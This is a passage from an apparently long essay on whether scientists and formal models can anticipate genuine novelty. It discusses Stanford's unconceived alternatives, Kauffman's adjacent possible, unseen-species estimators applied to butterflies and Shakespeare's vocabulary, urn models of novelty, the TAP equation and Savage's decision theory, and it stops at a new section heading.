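
Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if the right theory is among those they considered. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as the theories they held, and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least in fundamental theory.

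One of his main cases is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin proposed in 1868. According to Darwin, every part of the body sheds tiny particles, or gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, a mother's nose helps to cause her daughter's nose. Gemmules could also lie dormant, which explained why a trait might skip a generation.

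The alternative is that both noses have a common cause, the inherited material that passes down the family line and from which mother and daughter each develop. The mother's nose then has no effect on her daughter's. A common cause explains family resemblance as well as gemmules do, and dormant material explains skipped generations. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to conceive of this kind of explanation, rather than considering and rejecting it.

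Francis Galton and August Weismann later developed theories in which inherited material does pass from one generation to the next. Weismann supposed that the material was divided up as the body grew, so that each kind of cell received only the part it needed. Biologists now hold that nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and uses only some of them. Stanford argues that Darwin, Galton and Weismann all missed this possibility.

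Critics reply that three connected cases from nineteenth-century biology are a narrow basis for a conclusion about science in general. There are many more scientists now, and one may notice what another overlooks. Galton's theory appeared in the 1870s, within a decade of Darwin's, so the alternative of a common cause was soon conceived. This is a fair point about the common cause, though gene regulation took much longer to conceive.

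Other critics accept the history but argue that scientists can be confident in the parts of a theory that its success depends on, and that any unconceived successor will probably keep those parts. Dirac's sea is a difficulty for them, because his prediction relied on it and physicists later dropped it. Someone who accepts Stanford's conclusion can reserve some probability for theories that nobody has thought of.

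Stanford's argument is about scientists, who have intuition and experience, so it doesn't support the idea that people can anticipate what formal models can't. It also concerns a different kind of failure from the one in the general argument. Darwin didn't find the common-cause theory even though it was inside the space of theories he could express. He had the words "parent", "offspring" and "cause", and could have stated the theory in a sentence.

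### From empty places to new structures

All three predicted entities fitted a structure that someone had already written down. The best candidate for a formalism leading people to a new structure comes from the work that followed the omega-minus.

The mathematics of SU(3) also allows a family of three, and all the larger families can be built from it. Three choices made three times give 27 combinations, which divide into families of 10, 8, 8 and 1. The known heavy particles filled families of 8 and 10, but in Gell-Mann and Ne'eman's scheme no known particle belonged to a family of three. In 1964 Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that the heavy particles are made of three kinds of unknown constituent, now called quarks. Cheng sees this as a direct result of the same reasoning that led to the omega-minus. Gell-Mann regarded quarks as fictitious for several years.

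Here the formalism indicated a level of matter beneath the known particles, including how many constituents there were and how they combined, which is much more than filling a gap in a row. But the idea that particles are made of smaller ones was old, and Enrico Fermi and C. N. Yang had already applied it to mesons in 1949. In Banzhaf and colleagues' terms, physicists had "constituent" in their meta-model and added a new kind of constituent to the model.

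The omega-minus then raised a problem for the quark model. It consists of three strange quarks with their spins aligned, apparently all in the same state, and the rule that Dirac had used to fill his sea forbids this. Oscar Greenberg in 1964, and Moo-Young Han and Yoichiro Nambu in 1965, proposed versions of a further property with three possible values, now known as colour, so that the three quarks differ. No combination of charge, spin and strangeness defines colour, so it was novelty of the space for the quark model of 1964. Physicists could derive the contradiction from that model and so learn that something was missing, but they had to look outside the model for the missing property.

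In the paper that predicted the anti-electron, Dirac wrote that physics would progress by continually changing its axioms, and that working out the consequences of one fixed set would not be enough. But he thought physicists need not wait for experiments to force each change, and advised them to generalise the mathematics first and look for a physical meaning afterwards. One of his examples was non-Euclidean geometry, which had once seemed a pastime for logicians but which mathematicians had already developed by the time physicists needed it.

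## Can all the future uses of a thing be listed in advance?

Dirac and Gell-Mann described their new particles with quantities that physicists already used, such as mass and charge. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues argue that this can't be done for evolution, because organisms keep acquiring new functions that nobody can specify in advance. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) makes this case by comparing evolution with physics.

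A physicist can specify every position and momentum that billiard balls could have before anyone plays a shot, because the edges of the table limit where the balls can go. These possibilities make up the phase space, or state space. The laws of motion and the starting state determine the balls' path through it. The path may be impossible to predict in practice, but every state along it is already in the phase space.

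Physicists had to invent such spaces. According to Longo and colleagues, physicists looked for quantities that stay the same while a system changes, such as energy, and built the spaces from those. The observable features of organisms seem to include no comparable quantities. Even a single cell division produces daughter cells that differ slightly, and evolution builds on such differences. Longo and colleagues therefore conclude that evolution has no phase space that anyone can state in advance, and that no law entails its course. They accept, however, that physics might fully explain how an existing heart works.

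### From lungs to swim bladders

A swim bladder is a sac of gas that lets a fish hover at one depth. Longo and colleagues trace it to the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, and a sac holding both air and water could then evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. (Biologists usually trace it to the lungs of an earlier fish, from which lungfish also descend, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

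Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, but the bladder also made a new way of living possible. In their terms, the bladder "enables" the worm without causing it. Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the opportunities that existing things create. When fish had only lungs, the swim bladder was in the adjacent possible, but a worm that lives in swim bladders was not. In the interview *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, Kauffman explains that the living world expands into an adjacent possible that it has itself created.

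Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, say that flight feathers also changed use, having first evolved to regulate body temperature. Biologists call such changes preadaptations or exaptations. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every one that might occur in humans over the next three million years. To do so, they would have to list every environment people might live in and every bodily feature that might prove useful, and they could never know the list was finished.

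It seems right that nobody can list every future use of a thing, but some new uses are easier to foresee than others. Insects and pterosaurs flew long before birds did, so an observer of the first feathered dinosaurs could have known about flight and wondered whether feathers might be used for it. Longo and colleagues point out that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes independently, probably because of similar constraints. Someone who knew optics could have listed such an eye among the things evolution might produce.

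### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

Kauffman and Roli extend the argument to anything that has uses. They adopt the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which they define as "the use of X to accomplish Y". A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a can of paint or break a window. Its owner can also tie it to a stick to make a fishing spear, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. An engine block can power a car, serve as a tractor's chassis, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners.

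They claim that a thing has an indefinite number of uses, that these uses have no order, and that nobody can deduce one from another.

The number of uses a thing has seems indefinite, partly because new uses keep appearing. They point out that nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265. The number also depends on how finely someone distinguishes uses. Cracking a coconut on the left corner of an engine block may or may not count as a different use from cracking it on the right. People can settle that by convention, but they can't use a convention to predict which uses will appear later.

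The claim about deduction is true, but it doesn't show that a use can't be worked out from physical properties. The fact that an engine block can hold down papers doesn't imply that it can crack a coconut, but an engineer who knew the block's hardness and weight and the shell's strength could calculate that it would. Likewise, nobody can deduce buoyancy from breathing, but anyone who knows the densities of air and water can work out that a sac of air will lift a fish. However, the engineer couldn't get the idea of asking about coconuts from the engine block.

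### Does set theory break down?

Kauffman and Roli conclude that no mathematics based on set theory can model how new affordances arise, and they repeated this conclusion in *A Third Transition in Science?* (2023). The steps that lead to it don't work. Nearly all of mathematics can be built from sets, so the conclusion would rule out equations, geometry and even whole numbers for this purpose.

They begin with the axiom of extensionality, under which two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. They object that nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, or determine for good what the uses of anything are. But the axiom doesn't require anyone to list the members of a set. For example, nobody can list today the days next year on which it will hail in the town with the weather diary, or the days on which its church roof will leak, or tell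 whether the two sets match. The axiom implies only that if every hail day turns out to be a leak day, and every leak day a hail day, the sets are identical.

Their argument about numbers starts from a definition of zero as the set of all sets with no elements. They translate this as "the set of all objects that have exactly 0 uses", and reject it because they think every object has some use. But zero needs only a set with no members, such as the days next year on which it will both hail and not hail, so it doesn't matter whether useless objects exist. They also object that uses have no successors, while Peano's axioms define the whole numbers by a starting number and a successor for each number. But the axioms require successors only for the numbers, not for the things being counted, so a farmer can count sheep even though they have no natural order.

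The axiom of choice implies that every set has a well-ordering, meaning an ordering in which every non-empty part of the set has a first member. Kauffman and Roli reply that no ordering of future uses can exist. But the axiom implies only that some ordering exists, even if nobody can describe it. The real numbers in their usual order are not well-ordered, since there is no smallest number greater than zero. The axiom implies that some other ordering of them is a well-ordering, but the standard axioms do not prove that any particular description defines one. Uses are easier to order than real numbers, because anyone can sort written descriptions of them by length and then alphabetically.

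They anticipate part of this reply. They say that a real number is a string of familiar digits, whereas future uses do not yet have names. But it is easy to produce names in advance. They mention Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible 410-page book. With Borges's 25 symbols and about 1,312,000 characters to a book, the library would have 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books. That number is finite, and the books would include a description of every use anyone will ever find for a screwdriver, as long as the description fits into 410 pages. They answer that only a reader's experience distinguishes a meaningful book from gibberish. This is a good reason to think the library would not help anyone find a new use, but it is not a problem for set theory.

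Set theory can also handle change over time. Let U(t) be the set of uses that people have found for screwdrivers by year t. Shorting an electrical connection is in U(2026) but not in U(1265). U is an ordinary mathematical function, and each year's set includes all the earlier ones, so we can prove, without knowing any future use, that the number of uses found never falls. We can't calculate U(3026) from U(2026), but that is because we lack information about which uses will be in U(3026).

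Longo and colleagues have a better argument, because they acknowledge that physicists already use phase spaces that grow. Describing a gas takes six numbers for each particle, three for its position and three for its momentum, so the total changes if the gas exchanges particles with its surroundings. In quantum field theory, particles can appear and disappear spontaneously. But a new electron has the same properties as every other electron, so physicists know what kind of variable it will add and can calculate how likely it is to appear. The swim bladder added a kind of variable that nobody could have specified in advance.

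The strongest version of the argument is that nobody can name in advance all the variables that will matter to future organisms. This version doesn't need any claim about set theory.

### Can anyone assign probabilities?

Kauffman and Roli argue that models of new functions are not even approximations, and that any prediction from one would be "just a guess—possibly informed". They reason that probabilities require a sample space, meaning a list of the possible outcomes. For a die, the list has six members, and the symmetry of the die gives each of them a probability of one sixth. Nobody has such a list for future affordances, so they conclude that nobody can assign probabilities to them or estimate how far wrong a forecast might be, as forecasters can for a chaotic system.

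This rules out assigning separate probabilities to uses that nobody has described. But someone could still assign a probability to some new use appearing within ten years, as with the diary's "other" column. The sample space then has two outcomes, that a new use appears or that none does, and these cover every case. Kauffman and others have written equations for the rate at which new things appear. If guesses can be informed, it should be possible to check whether they do better than uninformed ones.

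### Would a complete physical description contain every use?

Critics of Kauffman can reply that birds and screwdrivers are made of particles. A complete record of where the particles are and how they move would include every bird in flight, even without using the word "flight". Succi (2022), in *The world beyond physics*, accepts that living structures lie within Newtonian phase space. As he presents Kauffman's argument, they occupy a corner so narrow that Newtonian dynamics cannot reach it. This is because the living world is not ergodic, meaning that it would not visit all its possible states however long it ran. Succi objects that modern physics goes well beyond Newton, and that it is still an open question whether Newtonian systems are ergodic.

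Kauffman and his co-authors support the claim about ergodicity with a calculation about proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. They suppose that each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe makes one protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Kauffman and Roli say that making every protein once would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, and Longo and colleagues give 10³⁹. Both figures are far too small. The universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the particles would have made 10⁸⁰ × 10⁴³ × 10¹⁷ = 10¹⁴⁰ proteins by now, and making them all would take about 10¹²⁰ times as long. This makes it even clearer that most possible proteins will never exist.

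But the calculation works only because we know how many proteins of this length are possible and can write each one as a string of 200 letters. A space of possibilities can stay the same even if most of them never occur. Longo and colleagues acknowledge this about glass, which settles into one of many possible arrangements that all belong to a stable phase space. In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer also failed to see how ergodicity was connected to the argument against set theory.

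Kauffman and Roli have another reply, about the direction of explanation. Hearts exist because they helped to keep animals alive, so the explanation of the part depends on the whole organism. They say that no theory containing such explanations can represent evolution as a trajectory through a space. This does not follow. In the Game of Life, a pattern that copies itself may spread across the grid. Its copying then explains why many of the later cells are alive, but every cell still obeys Conway's rules. Similarly, natural selection could explain why hearts exist even if every atom in them obeys the laws of physics.

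Kauffman's own definition of function also supports his critics' case. He defines a part's function as those of its effects that sustain the whole organism. A heart pumps blood and makes sounds, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. Someone with a complete physical description and enough computing power could test this by calculating what would happen if the heart pumped silently, or if it thumped without pumping. But they would first need to decide which particles to count as a heart and which of its effects to examine.

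### A fixed space with undecidable variables

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, makes this problem precise. "Prestatable" is Kauffman's word for what people can list before it arises. Palessandro assumes that a complete microscopic space exists and treats each larger-scale description as a way of grouping its states. "Rainy", for example, groups a vast number of arrangements of air and water. Two coins have four states, and there are 15 ways to group them. One grouping separates the states only by how the first coin landed, and another only by whether the coins match.

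If a deterministic system has finitely many states, someone can in principle list every grouping, run the system until it repeats, and note which variables matter along the way. So nothing about such a system is strictly unprestatable, though the search could take far more time and memory than anyone will ever have.

An infinite system has uncountably many groupings, so no list of finite descriptions covers them all. Palessandro gives this argument little weight because most of the groupings have no physical meaning. His main result concerns a system in which every variable that could matter already has a name. The system is an endless row of zeros and ones. The first digit is visible and the rest are hidden. At each step, a mechanism copies one of the hidden digits into the visible position or sets the visible digit to zero. Predicting the visible digit over the next three steps requires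 knowing only the hidden digits that the mechanism will copy in those steps. If it will copy the second digit, then the fifth, then the second again, only the second and fifth matter.

In one version, the mechanism copies the hidden digits in order, so the relevant variables keep changing, but anyone can predict when each will matter. In the other, the mechanism runs a universal computation and copies a given digit if and only if a corresponding program eventually halts. Anyone can run the system to a particular step to see which digits matter there, but no general method can determine, for every digit, whether it will ever matter, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

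So physics can fix the complete space of states even when nobody can work out which variables will become relevant. But Palessandro designed the system to have this property, and he does not show that evolution resembles it. Unlike the system Kauffman describes, Palessandro's also has names for all its variables from the start. And if the living world has only finitely many states, the strict result doesn't apply to it, though listing its future variables could still be impossible in practice.

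### Is the obstacle in the world or in us?

Kauffman and Roli respond to an objection about Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows the position of every particle and every force, by writing that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". They gave a different answer during peer review, when a reviewer asked whether the obstacle might only be a lack of knowledge, since the degrees of freedom of an organism's molecules might already specify a phase space too unwieldy to use. Their published response was that the obstacle is ontological, meaning that it concerns what exists, "because possibilities are ontological".

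The screwdriver and the swim bladder are good evidence that people cannot list all future uses, but they are not evidence that the possibilities don't exist yet, because someone who had overlooked an existing possibility would be just as surprised by a new use. *Biocosmology* (2022), which uses the adjacent possible as a modelling tool, leaves open whether predictive laws are lacking only in practice or also in principle.

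Van der Merwe (2023), in *Stuart Kauffman’s Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, argues that the ontological claim is incomplete. If unrealised possibilities are real, something should determine which ones there are. Kauffman can't appeal to natural law, because he holds that the living world develops independently of it, or to human intuition, because he thinks people don't know what is possible. But if nothing determines them, the adjacent possible might include flying spaghetti monsters. Kauffman could answer that physics limits what can happen without determining what does. That seems reasonable, but it brings back a fixed space of physical possibilities, with evolution selecting a path through it.

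### Mathematics for domains that grow

Even if possibilities come into existence over time, mathematicians have ways to reason about domains that are never complete. Kauffman and Roli briefly compare affordances to numbers in intuitionistic mathematics, an approach founded by L. E. J. Brouwer that treats mathematical objects as things people construct. One such object is a choice sequence, a list of whole numbers that someone extends one term at a time, perhaps by free choice. Suppose the first thousand terms are all 0. In ordinary logic, either every term is 0 or some term is not. An intuitionist doesn't assert this, because nothing has yet settled which is true. A rule that assigns a number to every choice sequence can use only finitely many terms of each, because only finitely many exist at any time.

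Choice sequences therefore allow exact reasoning about an open future, but the options for each term are fixed in advance. Someone could let the number 7 stand for the seventh new use of a screwdriver. The sequence could then show when that use appeared, but the mathematics would contain no description of what it was.

The philosopher Michael Dummett called a concept indefinitely extensible if any definite collection of things that fall under it can be used to define a further one outside the collection. The concept of a set is a standard example. Take any set A, and let R be the set of all members of A that do not contain themselves. If R were a member of A, it would contain itself exactly when it did not, which is impossible. So R is always a set outside A, and a rule determines it from A. A screwdriver also always has another use, but Kauffman and Roli deny that any rule leads from old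 uses to new ones. If they are right, the uses of a screwdriver are not indefinitely extensible in Dummett's sense.

Øystein Linnebo and Joel David Hamkins have studied potentialism, the view that a domain such as the sets can always grow. They treat each stage of growth as a possible world. "Possibly" means at this stage or some later one, and "necessarily" means at this stage and all later ones. These terms let us say precisely that no list of uses is ever complete: necessarily, whatever uses people have found, it is possible that they will find another.

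The right logic depends on how the stages branch. If any two paths of growth can always come together again, then anything that could become permanently true stays possible whichever path growth takes. Evolution seems to violate this. A fish could have a descendant with a swim bladder, and it would then be permanently true that it had one, but that possibility is lost if its line dies out first. A logic for evolution therefore has to allow branches that never rejoin. Hamkins has found that some systems of growing models of arithmetic have a weaker logic of this kind.

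Potentialism can thus describe an open-ended domain and derive consequences from how it grows. But to apply it to a particular case, someone has to specify what the later stages could contain, and mathematicians usually do this within ordinary set theory. A potentialist model of fish could include a stage with swim bladders only if the modeler had already thought of them.

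## Can a model say how much novelty to expect without describing it?

Someone who can't describe the next new thing may still be able to estimate how likely it is to appear. Statisticians have studied this problem mostly with species and words, and their simplest method uses a count of those that have appeared exactly once.

### Kinds seen once

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species. If the order of the catches carries no information, each of the 100 is equally likely to have come last. The last catch was a new species exactly when it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 20 of the 100. So the chance that the last catch was new is 20%, and the chance for the next catch is about the same.

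The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. I. J. Good, Turing's statistical assistant there, later published work on it.

The method suits populations with many rare kinds. It doesn't help the keeper of the two-word weather diary, who has seen sun and rain hundreds of times each. No kind of weather appears in the diary exactly once, so the method's estimate for hail is zero.

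A related formula predicts further ahead. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and Toulmin later gave the answer as 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75 when it includes species caught up to 15 times.

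The alternating signs look odd, but they follow from a short calculation. Suppose Corbet catches a certain species λ times in two years on average, with catches arriving at random. The chance of missing it for two years is e^−λ, and the chance of then catching it in the next two is 1 − e^−λ. Multiplying these gives

e^−λ(1 − e^−λ) = λe^−λ − (λ²/2)e^−λ + (λ³/6)e^−λ − …

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly one, two and three times in the first two years. Summing over all species shows that the expected number of new ones equals the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. Corbet had those counts, so he didn't need to know anything about the species he had missed.

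For a second trip t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the successive terms by t, t², t³ and so on. This makes the forecast badly wrong when t is much above 1. If Corbet had planned a trip three times as long, the six species he had caught 15 times would alone have added 6 × 3¹⁵, or about 86 million, to the forecast.

Statisticians can stabilize the formula by shrinking its later terms. Orlitsky and his co-authors proved that versions of this method work for any fixed population, up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of the number of observations. They also proved that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. Going from a thousand observations to a million therefore only doubles how far ahead anyone can forecast, relative to the size of the sample.

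### Shakespeare's unused words

In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) treated each distinct word in Shakespeare as a species. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, and 14,376 of those occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next word of a newly found work would have about a 1.6% chance of being one that does not appear in the known works.

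Efron and Thisted expected that a newly discovered body of Shakespeare's work, as large as the known one, would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. For a body ten times as large, they could only give a range of roughly 35,000 to 87,000. They estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, and showed that the data can't establish an upper limit, because he might have known a million more words so rare that only one of them was likely to appear in everything he wrote.

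They also fitted a formula of Fisher's, which matched the word counts closely but implied an infinite vocabulary. They wrote, "The data agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail!" A good fit to the kinds already seen is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict the distant future well.

Other methods give very different totals. In *Words, words, words*, published in the magazine *Significance*, James Jackson estimated Shakespeare's vocabulary from the overlap between plays. *Macbeth* and *Hamlet* gave an estimate of 10,618 words, which is fewer than Shakespeare is known to have used. Adding *Romeo and Juliet* raised the estimate to 79,231, and adding *The Merchant of Venice* lowered it to 58,044.

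In 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor attributed a 429-word poem, "Shall I die?", to Shakespeare, and Thisted and Efron applied their method to it. The poem is 0.0485% as long as the known works, so the expected number of new words was 14,376 × 0.000485, or 6.97, and the actual number was 9.

Nobody knows for certain who wrote the poem, so this match can't confirm the method. Poems of known authorship are a better test. According to the tables in *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021), four Shakespeare poems contained 7, 1, 14 and 7 new words. The expected numbers, which allow for how many rare words each poem has overall, were 7.1, 4.0, 7.9 and 8.2. The method predicted the total well (29 against an expected 27.2) but was less accurate for single poems. It was also a poor guide to authorship, because a poem by Marlowe had 10 new words against an expected 10.1.

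All these forecasts assume that the old sample is typical of the new one. Efron and Thisted said they would not expect their results to hold if the newly discovered works were all business letters.

### Probabilities without a list of species

Kauffman and Roli objected that nobody can assign probabilities without a list of possible outcomes. Zabell partly agrees. He imagines a traveller in unfamiliar country who comes across a giant panda, never having suspected that such an animal existed. The traveller could not have given pandas a probability beforehand, and Zabell says it makes no sense to talk of one.

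His solution is to list patterns of repetition instead of species. If the traveller observes three animals, there are only five possible patterns, which the traveller can write down before setting out: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. A stands for the first species seen, B for the second new species and C for the third.

| Pattern | Probability when θ = 2 |
|---|---|
| AAA | 1/6 |
| AAB | 1/6 |
| ABA | 1/6 |
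| ABB | 1/6 |
| ABC | 1/3 |

The probabilities add up to one, and we can calculate them without naming any animal. They come from an urn model that Zabell builds from a rule Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The urn starts with one black ball of weight θ. Whenever someone draws the black ball, they put it back along with a ball of a new colour. Whenever they draw a coloured ball, which has weight 1, they put it back with another of the same colour. After n draws the urn holds n coloured balls and the black one, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is θ/(n + θ), and the chance of drawing a colour that has come up k times is k/(n + θ).

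Suppose the traveller has seen ten birds: five of one species, three of another and one each of two more. With θ = 2 the urn produces about four colours in ten draws on average, so 2 is a reasonable choice. The chance that the next bird is a new species is then 2/12, or about 0.17, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 2/10. The chances for the four known species are 5/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. After 100 birds, the urn's chance of a new species falls to 2/102, however many species the traveller has found. A traveller who had found 60 would have good reason to think θ was wrong.

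In the table, AAB, ABA and ABB have the same probability because each contains one kind twice and another once. Zabell calls a random pattern exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many kinds appear once, twice, three times and so on. He shows that De Morgan's rule is the natural result of starting from ignorance about which species exist, though someone must still choose θ. Schipper connects such beliefs to the theory of rational choice in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, for a decision maker who is unaware of the objects she is about to sample.

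So the sample-space objection fails if it means that nobody can give a coherent probability to the arrival of something unknown. But exchangeability is a strong assumption. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of observations reasons as if sampling from a population with unknown but fixed proportions. That assumption is sensible for butterflies trapped in one forest over a few years, but much less sensible for the history of life, in which swim bladders first appeared, became common, and then gave other organisms a new place to live.

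### When one new thing leads to another

In De Morgan's urn, drawing a new colour does not make further new colours more likely. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) changed this in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* to capture Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible. Their urn has two settings, ρ (rho) for reinforcement and ν (nu) for triggering. After each draw, they return the ball with ρ more of the same colour. If that colour has not been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each of a different colour not already in the urn.

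For example, take ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and start with one red, one blue and one green ball. Someone draws red, puts it back with two more reds and, since red is new, adds one yellow and one purple. The urn now holds seven balls, four of them in colours nobody has drawn, so the chance of another novelty is 4/7. If red comes up again, two more reds go in and the chance falls to 4/9. If yellow comes up instead, the chance is 5/11, because yellow is new and so two more new colours are added.

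In the long run, the number of different colours depends on which setting is larger:

- If ν is smaller than ρ, the number grows as t^(ν/ρ), where t is the number of draws. In the example this is the square root of t, so four times as many draws give about twice as many colours.
- If the two are equal, it grows as t/log t.
- If ν is larger, it grows in proportion to t.

*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) adds the case ν = 0, where growth is only logarithmic, as in De Morgan's urn.

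When the number of different items grows as a power of t below 1, the pattern is called Heaps' law. Tria and colleagues found it in four sets of data, with exponents of 0.45 for words in Project Gutenberg texts, 0.77 for Wikipedia edits and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. On the music site Last.fm, the exponent was 0.68 for songs and 0.56 for artists. With an exponent of 0.45, doubling the length of a text adds about 37% to the number of different words. The urn can match any of these measured exponents with a suitable ratio of ν to ρ. A better test is whether the same ratio also predicts how common the rarer items are, which it did approximately.

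However, Heaps' law is not evidence that the space of possibilities is expanding. As Tria and colleagues acknowledge, random draws from a fixed population can produce the same curve if the frequencies of its members fall off in the right way. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports that one version of their urn produces exchangeable patterns. By Kingman's theorem, nobody could distinguish that version's output from draws from a fixed population.

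Tria and colleagues therefore also looked for clustering, grouping songs by artist and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. Events from the same group occurred closer together than in shuffled data, and an extended urn model that favours related colours reproduced this pattern. This is decent evidence that one novelty leads to another, but a listener working through an old album would create the same clusters, even though every song on it already existed. Most of these novelties are new only to a particular person, and all of them are inside the space of possibilities, since the researchers knew in advance that they were counting songs, pages, words and tags.

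*Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* reports that when ν is smaller than ρ, the spread in the number of novelties between runs of the urn stays proportional to the average, roughly as in real data. Percentage errors in forecasts of that number therefore don't shrink as the runs get longer. They would shrink if novelties arrived independently, because the spread would then grow only as the square root of the average. Two urns with the same settings can end up with very different numbers of colours because of what happened in the first few draws.

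### Kauffman's own equation

Kauffman himself helped to develop an equation for the growth of novelty, named TAP after the theory of the adjacent possible. It assumes that new objects arise from combinations of existing ones. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

where M(t) is the number of objects at step t and μ is the fraction that disappear at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that succeed. The sum runs from pairs up to combinations of everything.

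If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two objects make one pair, for a total of three. Three objects make three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. The next two totals are 127 and about 10³⁸.

With a lower success rate, the number of objects barely grows for a long time and then explodes. Suppose 1% of combinations succeed, starting from two objects. The only pair takes about 100 steps to yield a third object. The third object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the fourth takes at most 50 steps, the fifth at most 25, and the total can't exceed 200. In the simulation by Cortês and colleagues, the explosion came at step 85. When 0.4% of objects disappeared at each step, it came at step 167, but when 1% disappeared, all the objects died out.

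Economists and others have applied the TAP equation to income per person, the variety of manufactured goods and US patents. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) says it accurately reproduces the "hockey stick" of economic growth, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. That seems weak support for the idea of combination, because many equations produce this shape and TAP has several adjustable constants. The equation is also hard to use for forecasting. In one variant, Cortês and colleagues found that a long phase of steady exponential growth gave essentially no warning of the explosion that followed.

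The equation can't hold indefinitely either. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that the equation's continuous version reaches infinity at a definite date, though letting objects age can prevent this in some cases. No real economy will contain infinitely many goods, so something must slow the growth first, and the basic equation has no term for that.

TAP also fits awkwardly with Kauffman's argument that the adjacent possible can't be listed, because in the equation it can be. With three objects A, B and C, the candidates are the sets AB, AC, BC and ABC. The equation leaves out which combinations will work and what anyone would use them for. Kauffman could fairly say that this was his point, and that the equation is about the number of new things rather than their nature. But then he has to accept that people can model the pace of novelty, even if they can't yet do it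 well.

### What counts as a new kind

Anyone using these models has to decide when two things are of the same kind. Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" as different words. Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, point out that "Shall I die?" uses "bare" as a noun, which Shakespeare does nowhere else. Thisted and Efron counted it as a familiar word because the adjective and verb occur 59 times. (Matthews later said that this unpublished draft contained major errors, but the point about "bare" doesn't depend on its calculations.) If they had counted the noun as a separate word, the poem would have had ten new words instead of nine.

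A convention can fix this problem for words, but it is more serious for biological functions. A lung that has taken in a little water might be a poor lung or the start of a swim bladder, and an observer could tell which only after seeing what became of it. Counting new functions as they arise requires a test that can identify them at the time, and no statistical model provides one.

Even a perfect estimate of how many new things will appear would leave out their effects, which are often what people most want to know. A port inspector who estimates that one shipment in fifty will carry an unfamiliar insect can use that figure to decide how many inspectors to hire, but can't tell from it whether the insect will eat the local crops. The inspector might estimate the probability of harm from how often past new arrivals turned out to be pests, but this works only if the next new insect resembles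 the earlier ones in that respect.

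## Can a theory of rational choice represent what the agent has not thought of?

A port inspector who can estimate how many unfamiliar insects will arrive still has to decide what to do about them. To apply the standard theory of rational choice, which Leonard Savage set out in The Foundations of Statistics (1954), she must also list every state the world might be in, every act available to her, and the outcome of each act in each state. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she had given every state a probability and every outcome a value, and then picked the act with the highest expected value.

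Savage did not believe anyone could do this for life as a whole. He likened his theory to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposite approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses these proverbs to explain his terms. In a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world they can't cross some bridges until they reach them. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes his father's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess by looking that far ahead.

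The rules of chess describe every possible position, so a player lacks only the time to work through them. Someone planning a picnic also lacks a complete list of what could happen, because something she has never heard of might spoil the picnic.

### Why one list of states leaves no room for unawareness

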